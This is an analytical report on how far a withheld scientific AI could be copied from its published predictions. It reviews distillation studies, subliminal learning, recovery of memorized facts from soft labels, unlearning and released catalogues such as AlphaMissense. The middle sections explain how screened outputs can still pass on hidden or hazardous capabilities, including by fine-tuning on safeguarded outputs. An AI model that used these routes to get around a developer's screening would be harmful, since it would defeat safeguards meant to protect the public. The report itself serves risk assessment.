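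A developer therefore can't assume that a copy will be ignorant of a topic just because the corpus omits it. But chess may make learning an omitted topic look easier than it would be in science, because a third queen moves exactly like the first, whereas answering a dangerous chemistry question might require a fact that none of the safe questions involve.

A less extreme change also weakened the smallest student that Ruoss and colleagues trained. Its rating against other programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539 when the pieces started in a shuffled order.

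In the atomic simulations, the students' errors also grew outside the conditions their training covered. One student, trained on hydrogen at densities up to 1.6 g/cm³, gave results nearly identical to DFT's in that range but became less accurate at higher densities. Another, trained on porous silica, produced physically impossible results when the pores were very large. A copier could detect such failures only with outside calculations or experiments, because the corpus would contain nothing to compare the results with.

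### Learning the teacher's mistakes

A student model can inherit its teacher's errors even on inputs similar to its training data. Gardner and colleagues trained a student on the output of a chemical reaction model they knew was flawed. Simulations with the teacher produced impossible molecules after 800 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and simulations with the student did so after 600.

*Accelerating interatomic potential development through student-driven exploration and reliability-aware distillation* (2026) compared ways to correct such errors with a few new DFT results. Retraining the teacher on these results and having it relabel all the data produced a more accurate student than replacing only the labels for which a DFT result was available, because retraining also corrected labels for cases that had not been recalculated. This method requires access to the teacher. A copier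 with a fixed corpus could run experiments and replace individual answers, but the other answers would keep their errors.

Chemists can also choose a better teacher. *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need* (2026) tested 128 released versions of 22 kinds of model against 2,000 DFT results before choosing one. Someone copying a particular withheld model doesn't have this option.

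Accurate predictions can also mislead a model trained on them. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied protein-design models, which take a shape and propose an amino acid sequence that would fold into it, the reverse of AlphaFold's task. They collected about 20,000 proteins whose shapes were available both from experiments and from AlphaFold. The two versions differed by about 0.2 Å on average, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

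The researchers trained the same model designs on each version and tested them all on experimental shapes. For three of the five models, the table gives the percentage of amino acids the model got right. The last column is for training on AlphaFold shapes that the researchers had corrected.

| Model | Experimental shapes | AlphaFold shapes | Corrected AlphaFold shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.6 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
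| ProteinMPNN | 42.3 | 26.5 | 35.2 |
| PiFold | 43.7 | 17.7 | 35.4 |

The model that did best with experimentally determined protein shapes did worst with AlphaFold's predicted ones. Tan and colleagues attribute this to angles and bond lengths, which vary quite a lot in real proteins but stay close to typical values in AlphaFold's predictions.

For example, suppose AlphaFold always predicted a certain angle as 111.0° next to one amino acid and 110.5° next to another, while in real proteins both angles varied by several degrees. A student model could score well in training by using the angle to identify the amino acid, and a more powerful student would be more likely to learn this pattern. But the pattern would come from AlphaFold's predictions and be almost useless for real proteins.

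This did much more harm than the errors in the chess and mutation studies, probably because the predictions were used differently. VespaG used GEMME's predictions as labels, and its inputs were natural proteins in training and testing. In the design study, the predictions were the inputs, so the students trained on AlphaFold's tidy shapes and then had to work with messier real ones. A copier might make the same mistake by training a student to infer the causes of a scientist AI's published results, then giving it real measurements.

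The correction required experimental data. Tan and colleagues deliberately damaged experimental protein structures, trained a small network to repair them, and then ran AlphaFold's predicted structures through the network. Across the five models, this recovered between 55% and 68% of the lost accuracy.

### What the students had besides the labels

In most of these experiments, the researchers had more to work with than the teacher's output. The protein students usually started from models already trained on natural sequences, and the atomic students learned from a teacher that the experimenters could query and adjust. A teacher's output can also help when researchers have true data. *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) found that students trained on both DFT results and a teacher's internal estimates did better than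 identical networks trained on DFT results alone.

The chess students had the least to build on, since they were trained from scratch using only Stockfish's answers. They needed the most labels, and a large gap with Stockfish remained. Someone copying a scientist AI would probably be closer to the position of VespaG's developers, who could build on good open models and years of public measurements. The corpus would then have to supply only what those lacked.

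The table shows what each copy started from and which level of replication it reached. It leaves out the protein design study because that study's student models were not trained to do what AlphaFold does.

| Study | Starting point and other help | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | New network | Well short of level 2, judged by playing strength |
| Mészáros and colleagues | New network | Part of level 1, with the same move in 56% of ordinary positions |
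| Gardner and colleagues | New networks, with the teacher on call | Close to level 2 under the conditions covered |
| Marquet and colleagues | Open model with 3 billion parameters | Level 2, except for viruses |
| Dinh and colleagues | Members of the teacher's own family | Level 2, with some students passing the teacher |
| Melnyk and colleagues | Open model with 420 million parameters | Part of level 1, for one output |
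| Airas and Zhang | New network, with real structures as inputs and labels | Probably close to level 2 for one output, on an easier task |

None of the studies tested level 3, the ability to form new theories, because none of the teachers has that ability. Stockfish evaluates positions under rules that people gave it, and the protein and atomic models predict quantities that scientists had already defined.

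## Experiments on whether outputs pass on knowledge they do not state

A developer would probably screen a withheld model's output and publish only what it judged safe. But a student model may still learn what was left out. The chess student solved puzzles of a kind removed from its training because the rules it had learned also covered the missing positions. Researchers have also looked at whether a student can learn in less obvious ways, by picking up its teacher's abilities from text on an unrelated subject or recovering missing facts from the probabilities given for other facts.

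### Traits and skills in unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything else, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about the animal, on the remaining lists. When they asked the copy for its favorite animal, it often named the same one. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it appeared for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

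The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student's answers named cats 3% of the time when the researchers adjusted all its weights, and 87% when they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, using a common method called LoRA. With 500,000 lists, they also got strong transfer when they adjusted all the weights, which counts against Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. Repeating a small set of lists 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones, so a corpus that keeps growing could pass on more than a small one.

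Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a teacher's outputs can pass on a skill, which is closer to scientific knowledge than a favorite animal is. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, which raised its accuracy to 95.2%. They then had it answer ordinary requests, removed any that mentioned counting or spelling, and kept 11,000. Training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

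The student could already count letters a little, so the researchers also tested a skill it lacked completely. The teacher learned to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights, which nobody could guess from general knowledge. Its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's output. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with all digits removed, and its predictions explained 38%. A linear formula fitted to the real data explains 27%, so the student had learned something about the network's nonlinear behavior. It did so only when it received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. When trained on the text alone, the student learned the format of the answers, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

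### Why the starting model matters

In all these experiments, the teacher and student began as the same model. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not pass between different models, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this.

In a toy example, a model has two weights, both starting at 1. Its number output is their sum, and its owl score is the first weight. Training the teacher on owls raises its first weight to 1.2, which raises its number output from 2 to 2.2. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to output 2.2. Gradient descent, the usual training method, raises both of the student's weights equally, to 1.1. Its owl score therefore rises by 0.1, half as much as the teacher's, although its training data contained only a number.

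Now suppose the student is a different model, whose owl score is the first weight minus the second. The same training would raise both weights equally, so its owl score would not change.

In general, let δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how much the published output changes with each weight. If δ is small, the student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is proportional to

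δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

which is never negative. The step therefore can't take the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the published output is about. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Cloud and colleagues also tested this with a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the student never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's outputs for the digits during training. It still recognized more than half of the digits in the test.

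The theory covers only one small training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the digit experiment over many steps and found that the overlap stayed weak but positive throughout.

Later results from tests between different models are mostly consistent with those of Cloud and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another open model, OLMo. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from a different family, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. Its score went from 9.8% to 9.5%, though it reached 80.9% when they taught it the task directly.

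A shared start isn't strictly necessary, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo ran thousands of trials with small models for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), and some preference passed between every kind of pair they tried. The table gives the share of students that became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in a control group, and the typical gain among those students. All rows but the last are for versions of Pythia, a small open model.

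| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A few pairs of different models did much better than this. The largest gain was 86 points for models with the same initial weights and 61 points for models with different ones. The strongest results often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so the student would be a poor copy.

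### Facts hidden in probabilities

Soft labels can reveal missing facts more directly. A copier can recover all of Phuong and Lampert's simple teacher, including everything it memorized, from as many soft labels as the teacher has inputs. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) demonstrated this with a teacher of the same kind that had 1,600 inputs. The teacher memorized about 2,000 examples whose yes-or-no labels were random, so no rule connected one example to another. A student that received the teacher's exact scores for 80% of the examples could label at least 99% of the others correctly.

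This result held in part for the language model GPT-2. The teacher memorized 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students learned from the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and were tested on the rest, where random guessing would score 0.1%. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences scored 21%, 52% and 65%, respectively.

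Outputs can pass on knowledge they do not state because a network stores all its facts in the same weights. Its exact probabilities for one sequence depend on weights that also store information about other sequences, so each label made from those probabilities gives a little information about sequences not in the corpus.

The student in this experiment, though, received more information than a developer would probably publish. Every label listed probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The student that saw 20% of the sequences received 1.2 million probabilities and recovered about 1,000 missing facts, or roughly one fact per 1,200 probabilities. A high setting for what is called temperature also brought small probabilities closer to large ones. At the temperature used for GPT-2, probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% become 58.5% and 41.5%. A developer would more likely publish the original figures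 rounded to 100% and 0%, which would remove most of this information. In a related experiment, the students' results no longer depended on what the teacher had learned when the temperature was so low that the labels were almost bare answers.

What the student learns also depends on which answers the labels include. In experiments with small networks, Behrens and Zdeborová removed all examples of one class from the student's training data. The student could still identify some members of that class because the labels for other examples gave the class a small probability. When the researchers also deleted those probabilities, the student did badly on the class.

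Tang and colleagues had student models write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Animal preferences then passed between different models about as easily as between identical ones. Most of the transfer came from the probabilities for animal names, even though the text mentioned no animals. When the researchers removed those names from a small Pythia model's probabilities, almost none of its preference passed to a larger one. A developer that screens only the main answer to each question could therefore leave dangerous information in the list of unlikely alternatives.

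Ordinary distillation seems to pass on few memorized facts. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text, then distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. They counted a passage as memorized if a model could continue it word for word for 50 tokens. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size did not memorize in normal training. The student memorized 18 of these, and a second student, trained on text the teacher wrote, memorized 50.

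Both students trained on text that a screened corpus would not contain, which gave them an advantage over a copier. The first trained on the passages themselves, and the second on the teacher's continuations of their opening words. However, the students were much smaller than the teacher, and a larger copy might be able to store more of the teacher's facts.

### Teachers that have lost the knowledge

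A developer could also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its output. Methods for doing this, called unlearning, usually hide an ability without erasing it, and brief retraining restores it.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden ability passes to a student trained on its outputs. In one experiment, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They trained a student, starting from random weights, on the suppressed model's output probabilities. They then retrained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps. The teacher recovered its Korean quickly, but the student learned Korean much more slowly, in some cases at close to the pace of a model that had never seen it. They found the same pattern in arithmetic after suppressing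 multiplication and division but keeping addition and subtraction.

Unlike the students in the owl experiments, this student did not share its teacher's starting weights, which may explain why it did not get the hidden ability the teacher still had. The teacher had also stopped using its Korean, whereas the letter-counting teacher could still count letters while it answered other questions.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is more worrying for a developer. They trained two students to match, almost perfectly, a teacher that had never been trained on Korean. One student started from random weights and the other from a model that had been trained on Korean. Both gave the same answers, but the second regained its Korean after a little retraining. A copy built from an open model would likewise keep much of that model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, even if the corpus never mentions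 it.

These were small models, and the evidence from larger ones is weaker. With a 2-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues used a version of the method that takes less compute and only partly scrambles the weights. This slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off.

Leaving a subject out of training from the beginning has worked on a larger scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents about biology that could be misused. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored near chance on the filtered subject when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They were still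 well behind the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on that subject, while other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models had read a great deal of other science but could not work out the missing facts from it. They could use those facts when the researchers put a passage containing them in the question. A copy that had never learned a subject could likewise use material from elsewhere if it were put in the question.

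### What a withheld scientist AI might pass on

A withheld scientist AI would probably still have the knowledge its developer wanted to keep back. The guardrail blocks answers but doesn't change the network, so the system could use dangerous knowledge when answering safe questions. It would be more like the letter-counting teacher than the teacher with suppressed Korean. The developer could instead filter the training data, or publish only the output of a version that had unlearned the dangerous subject. Either choice might make the system worse at safe questions in related fields.

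Outsiders would usually lack the other ingredient, a shared starting model. If the developer trained the system from scratch and kept every version private, a copier would have to start from a different model and, judging by the experiments, would probably pick up little of the system's knowledge from unrelated text. A copier could start from the same model if the developer had built on an open one. Text alone might then be enough to strengthen an ability the open model already had, as it was for counting letters.

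The scientist AI's probabilities would help someone training a copy, but it gives only one per statement, while Behrens and Zdeborová's student models received 1,000 per example. Recovering an unstated fact would therefore take far more labels, and rounding the probabilities would make it harder still. Predictions that rank many possible answers, such as a list of candidate materials, would reveal more than a single probability.

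How close the omitted field is to the published one may matter most, because a student model can generalize from one to the other without any hidden signal or shared initialization. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training open models on a stronger model's harmless outputs raised their ability in a related hazardous field. A scientist AI would publish in fields close to the ones it left out, and its theories would be meant to cover cases nobody had asked about. Screening will therefore probably protect isolated facts, such as an unpublished measurement, better than it protects anything that follows from a published law.

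A developer could check for all of this before publishing by training its own students on the corpus and testing them on the questions it had left out. It would need to try several open models and training methods, since anyone who tested only the student that named cats 3% of the time would have thought Feng and colleagues' number lists were almost harmless.

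## Scientific catalogues published while the model stayed closed

Developers have published several large catalogues of scientific predictions, in at least one case while keeping the model's weights private. These releases show how outsiders choose to use a large public corpus, though nobody designed them as tests of copying.

### AlphaMissense

A missense variant is a one-letter change in DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Most do little or no harm, but some cause diseases such as sickle-cell anemia. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), experts had classified only about 0.1% of the 71 million possible variants. DeepMind used its AlphaMissense model to score all 71 million and published the scores.

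The release also covers all 216 million possible single amino acid changes in the standard human proteins. *AlphaMissenseR* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists another 421 million scores for alternative versions of those proteins. The files total only 6.1 GB.

DeepMind withheld AlphaMissense's trained weights but published nearly everything else. Cheng, Novati and colleagues (2023) described the method in *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense*. They started from AlphaFold and trained it further to distinguish variants common in humans and related primates, which they treated as harmless, from variants nobody had observed, which they treated as harmful. The code's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists the network design and training losses among the parts provided and the trained weights as left out.

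The scores are soft labels. *Predictions for AlphaMissense* (2023) explains that users can read each one as the probability that the variant causes disease. A score with four decimal places can carry up to 13.3 bits, so 216 million scores can carry up to 2.9 billion bits. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, and AlphaMissense should be similar in size, so the scores can carry up to about 31 bits per parameter. Qiu and colleagues needed about one bit per parameter to describe their language models. Scores for neighboring changes share much of their information, so the true total is much lower, but the corpus is probably not too small to train a copy.

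Copiers can also undo the last step of the calculation. DeepMind used logistic regression to turn the network's raw output into probabilities. Mazza, Gastaldello and colleagues (2025), in *HapScoreDB*, reversed this with the formula

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

One of the first variants in the file has a probability of 0.2937, which becomes −0.88, and another has 0.3296, which becomes −0.71. The result is the raw output multiplied by one unknown constant and shifted by another. A copier doesn't need to know either constant, because the last layer of a student network can learn any such scaling and shift. Phuong and Lampert's simple teacher could be solved exactly on this scale.

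At first, DeepMind allowed only non-commercial use of the predictions. On March 13, 2024, it moved them to a Creative Commons Attribution license (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone use them for any purpose, including training a model, as long as they credit the source. DeepMind can't revoke this permission for people who follow the license.

### Why nobody seems to have rebuilt it

More than three years after the release, nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a copy of AlphaMissense on its scores. Technical difficulty is probably not the reason, because VespaG came close to AlphaMissense's accuracy after training on 39 million of GEMME's scores, and AlphaMissense's catalogue contains more than five times as many.

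Most people who want an AlphaMissense score can look it up. The catalogue covers every question of one kind, so a copy that agreed with it perfectly on those questions would only give the same answers more slowly. Anyone who wants a working model can also follow the published method without using the scores, since AlphaFold 2's weights and large databases of human variants are public.

Rival predictors provide much of the same information as AlphaMissense. In *AnnotateMissense*, Muneeb and Ascher (2026) trained a model on 303 pieces of information about each variant, including its AlphaMissense score, to predict how experts had classified it. They measured accuracy with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. The table shows how accuracy changed when they removed some of the information.

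| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.9411 |
| Without AlphaMissense and ESM | 0.9409 |
| Without any earlier predictors or data on how common variants are | 0.7582 |

Removing AlphaMissense but keeping the other predictors made almost no difference. Some of those predictors may have learned from the same expert classifications, which would make the top two figures too high. The full model scored 0.7613 on variants that experts classified later.

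A copy would be more useful for questions the catalogue doesn't cover. People often have several variants in the same protein, and one change can worsen the effect of another or compensate for it. Mazza and colleagues wanted to score such combinations, but without the weights they couldn't run AlphaMissense on a protein that already contained another change. Instead, they added or averaged the converted scores of the separate variants.

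Adding the converted scores of two variants can make the pair look safer than either variant alone. For two variants with the probabilities above, 0.2937 and 0.3296, the scores add to −1.59, which corresponds to a probability of 0.17. Averaging gives 0.31. Neither substitute can detect an interaction between the two changes.

A student network could at least take the altered protein as its input, but the catalogue has no examples of combinations to train it on. DeepMind invites researchers who need predictions outside the catalogue to email a request. This is slow query access, and DeepMind sees every question before deciding whether to answer.

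### Folding models trained on AlphaFold's structures

Researchers have made much more use of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures as training data. The public database has more than 200 million of them. The *License and Disclaimer* from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the database, allows academic and commercial use under the same CC BY license. AlphaFold 2's weights are also public, so nobody needs to train a copy. But a model trained only on the database still gives some idea of how much a student model can learn from a fixed corpus.

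AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on predicted structures. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) used an early version to predict structures for about 350,000 proteins and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained the same design again from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and experimental structures, and the second network was considerably more accurate.

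Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained *SimpleFold*, a family of models that do not use AlphaFold's specialized design. The largest has 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 8.6 million predicted structures in one large set, 270,000 in a smaller, higher-quality set, and about 160,000 experimental structures. The large set included predictions from Meta's ESMFold as well as AlphaFold's database. SimpleFold also received input from ESM-2, the open protein language model that VespaG used.

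The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how closely a predicted shape matches the experimental one. A perfect match scores 1. CASP14 is the harder of the two tests.

| Model | Predicted structures in training | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | About 2 million | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 1.6 billion | About 2 million | 0.835 | 0.712 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | About 9 million | 0.837 | 0.720 |
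| AlphaFold 2 | | 0.863 | 0.845 |

The largest student reached 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on the easier test and 85% on the harder one. It had almost twice as many parameters as the next-largest model and trained on about four times as many predicted structures, but scored only 0.002 and 0.008 higher on the two tests. Adding more structures of the same kind would therefore probably not close the gap with AlphaFold 2.

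Missing input is a more likely cause, as it may have been for AFDistill. SimpleFold uses a single sequence and what ESM-2 has learned about proteins in general, but not the related proteins that AlphaFold 2 looks up. ESMFold also works from a single sequence, and it scored 0.701 on CASP14.

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) taught protein folding to Qwen3-8B, a general chat model. They kept its original weights fixed, trained add-on LoRA weights, and used a separate protein language model to supply the input. They trained on about 1.6 million structures from AlphaFold's database and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. The main training took about three weeks on eight GPUs.

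On 334 single proteins from the FoldBench test, RumiFold scored 0.840, the same as the largest SimpleFold. AlphaFold 3, which looks up related proteins, scored 0.937. Lu and colleagues didn't test AlphaFold 2, so the result doesn't show how close RumiFold came to its teacher. Adding the new skill also lowered the original chat model's scores on four general tests by 14 to 21 percentage points. Still, a small university group added a specialized scientific skill to an open language model in a few weeks, and someone copying a scientist AI might take the same approach.

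Both teams selected their training data using the confidence scores published with each AlphaFold structure. SimpleFold's developers generally required an average confidence above 80 out of 100, and RumiFold's required at least 70. If these scores are reliable, a copier can discard many of the teacher's mistakes without doing an experiment. The probabilities from a scientist AI would allow the same kind of filtering.

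AlphaFold's predicted structures have unnaturally regular angles, which caused problems for the protein-design models. The angles probably did less harm here because the structures were used as labels rather than inputs.

### When the copiers could run the teacher

In *SeedFold*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a training set of 26.5 million structures. Only 3.3 million came from the public AlphaFold database. The team, at the Chinese company ByteDance, made another 23.1 million by running AlphaFold 2's released weights on proteins from MGnify, a collection of genetic sequences from microbes in the environment.

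| Source | Structures | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 180,540 | 50% |
| AlphaFold's public database | 3,326,991 | 8% |
| AlphaFold 2, run by the team | 23,075,211 | 42% |

SeedFold is therefore mostly evidence of what copiers can do when they have the teacher's weights. The team could choose proteins that the selected part of the database covered poorly. Only about 2 million of the 23 million new proteins were similar enough to belong to a group already in the database. The new proteins were also longer, with a median length of 435 amino acids, compared with 95 for those taken from the database.

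When Zhou and colleagues removed the predictions partway through training, the model quickly got worse at predicting the shapes of single proteins. They removed both sets at once, so the test doesn't show how well SeedFold would have done with the public database alone.

### The rivals of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind gives the model's weights to approved people at non-commercial organizations. According to its *AlphaFold 3* request form, applicants may not use the model's output to train similar models.

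Other developers produced similar models anyway. Chai-1 appeared in October 2024, Boltz-1 in November and ByteDance's Protenix in January 2025. Wang and colleagues describe all three as reproductions of AlphaFold 3's design. The models' developers didn't need AlphaFold 3's predictions because they worked from the published method and public data, including the Protein Data Bank.

The table comes from Zhou and colleagues' comparison on FoldBench. It shows the percentage of cases in which each model placed two molecules together acceptably.

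| Model | Two proteins | Antibody and target | Protein and small molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 72.9 | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| Chai-1 | 68.5 | 23.6 | 51.2 |
| Boltz-1 | 68.3 | 33.5 | 55.0 |
| Protenix 0.5 | 71.5 | 41.0 | 62.3 |
| SeedFold | 74.0 | 53.2 | 63.1 |

The early rivals were close to AlphaFold 3 on pairs of proteins but far behind on antibodies. By the end of 2025, SeedFold had overtaken it on both but was slightly behind on small molecules. A second version of SeedFold scored 66.5 on small molecules, ahead of AlphaFold 3, but 46.9 on antibodies. On single proteins, Lu and colleagues found almost no difference between AlphaFold 3, at 0.937, and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, at 0.935.

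DeepMind forbids training similar models on AlphaFold 3's output, but AlphaFold 2's structures remain free to use, and they helped train SeedFold, which beats AlphaFold 3 at several tasks. A developer can set stricter terms for a new system, but not for a corpus it has already released under an open license.

These cases suggest that publishing the method can matter more than publishing the predictions when the data are also public. Bengio and colleagues have published the design of the scientist AI in some detail, so outsiders could build their own system and might prefer that to copying. But they would need far more computing power than folding models require, and they would lack any private experimental results the developer had collected.

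DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 probably had little to do with safety. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), DeepMind concluded that the model was safe to release and would add little to the risk from similar tools already available. A developer withholding a model because it was much more dangerous than its rivals would have to consider how soon those rivals might catch up.

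### What terms of use can enforce

AlphaGenome, another DeepMind model, predicts how changes in DNA affect the way genes switch on and off. Its weights are public, as GenomicsxAI's *Porting AlphaGenome to PyTorch* notes, but DeepMind limits them to non-commercial use.

In September 2026 DeepMind also published the AlphaGenome Atlas, which has predictions for all 9 billion possible one-letter changes to the human genome. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers previously had to run such a model on one variant at a time or test variants in the laboratory. The Next Web's *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease research* (2026) reports that the Atlas is a petabyte in size and free for academic use. That is about 110 kilobytes per variant, whereas AlphaMissense's catalogue has a single number for each variant. The Atlas also gives each variant a summary score that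 combines AlphaGenome's predictions with AlphaMissense's.

Someone with enough storage could learn a great deal about AlphaGenome from this. The main obstacle is legal, because in mid-2025 Google DeepMind's terms for the online version prohibited using its output to train similar models that predict the effects of genetic variants.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which covers the weights, defines a derivative to include any model made to perform like AlphaGenome by transferring patterns from its weights or output, including through distillation or training on synthetic output. Non-commercial groups appear to be allowed to make and share such a model if they pass on the same terms, including the ban on commercial use.

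If somebody breaks the terms, Google can end their right to use AlphaGenome, require them to delete their copies, and seek a court order to stop them. Google must first find out who did it. It expects that to take time, so the terms allow claims for up to two years after it learns of a breach, or longer where the law permits.

DeepMind puts a unique identifier in each AlphaFold 3 weights file it sends out and records who received it. If a file leaks, DeepMind can use the identifier to tell whose copy it was. But a student model trained on AlphaFold 3's predicted structures would not contain the identifier, so DeepMind would need other evidence, such as a mark in the predictions, errors shared by both models or testimony from someone involved.

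The predictions can also reach people who never agreed to the terms. Users may publish and share output from AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome if they attach a notice about its conditions of use. EMBL-EBI describes similar rules for AlphaFold Server, a website that runs AlphaFold 3. A structure might pass from a paper to a combined dataset to someone's training set, and the notice could disappear along the way. It isn't clear that a court would hold the person who trains on that structure to terms they had never seen.

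Companies with a reputation and assets to protect have good reason to obey such terms anyway. Zhou and colleagues left AlphaFold 3 out of one of their detailed comparisons because of its license, although they were building a direct competitor. They gave a technical reason for training on AlphaFold 2's structures, so it's hard to know whether the ban on using AlphaFold 3's output affected that choice.

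Someone who wants a copy to make a weapon is already planning a much more serious crime than breaking a license. But terms of use might still reduce the danger by stopping large companies and universities from training and releasing good copies that such a person could download.

### Weather forecasts and the ERA5 archive

In weather forecasting, student models have outperformed the physics-based system used to produce their training data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes ERA5, an hourly archive of the state of the global atmosphere. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was made. A physics-based model forecasts the next few hours from an earlier state, software adjusts the result to fit measurements from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources, and the cycle repeats.

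Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained a network called GraphCast on 39 years of this archive to predict the weather six hours ahead. GraphCast made 10-day forecasts by repeating this step. It was more accurate than ECMWF's leading single forecast from a physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures, each combining a quantity such as temperature, a height and a forecast lead time.

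The observations in the archive help explain how a student could do this. Suppose the physics-based model always forecasts temperatures 2 °C too low over a plateau. A student trained on its forecasts would learn the same error. In ERA5, measurements would have corrected most of this error, so a student trained on the archive would learn more accurate temperatures.

ERA5 is therefore a poor analogy for a corpus of pure predictions. It is more like the record after other scientists have tested many of a scientist AI's predictions and published the results. Someone who trained a copy on both the predictions and the results might get a more accurate model than the withheld one, at least in fields where people run many tests.

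GraphCast still depends on ECMWF's physics-based model. Each forecast has to start from a complete picture of the current atmosphere, which ECMWF produces by combining new observations with that model. A copy of a scientist AI could similarly depend on the developer if it needed the developer's newest theories or data as input.

### A corpus of mathematical proofs

The closest thing so far to a corpus of published theories is a set of 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026. They were written by a model it had not released and contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the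 proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

Unlike the catalogues of predictions, these manuscripts contain arguments as well as answers. A proof sets out each step and often introduces a new idea that applies to other problems.

The corpus is small by the standards of AI training. At a guess of 20,000 tokens per manuscript, based on about 20 pages of dense mathematics, the 722 manuscripts contain about 14 million tokens. Proof code is usually longer than the prose it formalizes. Assuming 100,000 tokens for each of the roughly 325 papers that have it, the code would add about 32 million. The total of about 47 million is less than a third of the ChatGPT text that Gudibande and colleagues used, and about 0.1% of what Busbridge and colleagues used to train a 1.8-billion-parameter student from scratch.

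A copier would therefore have to start from an open model that was already good at mathematics. There might then be enough manuscripts to train it, since Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 examples. But their examples included full reasoning traces, whereas the manuscripts are finished papers.

The published selection of problems also leaves out the model's failures. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and made publishable progress on about 9% of them. A student trained only on the manuscripts would see hundreds of successful arguments but learn little about recognizing an approach that isn't working.

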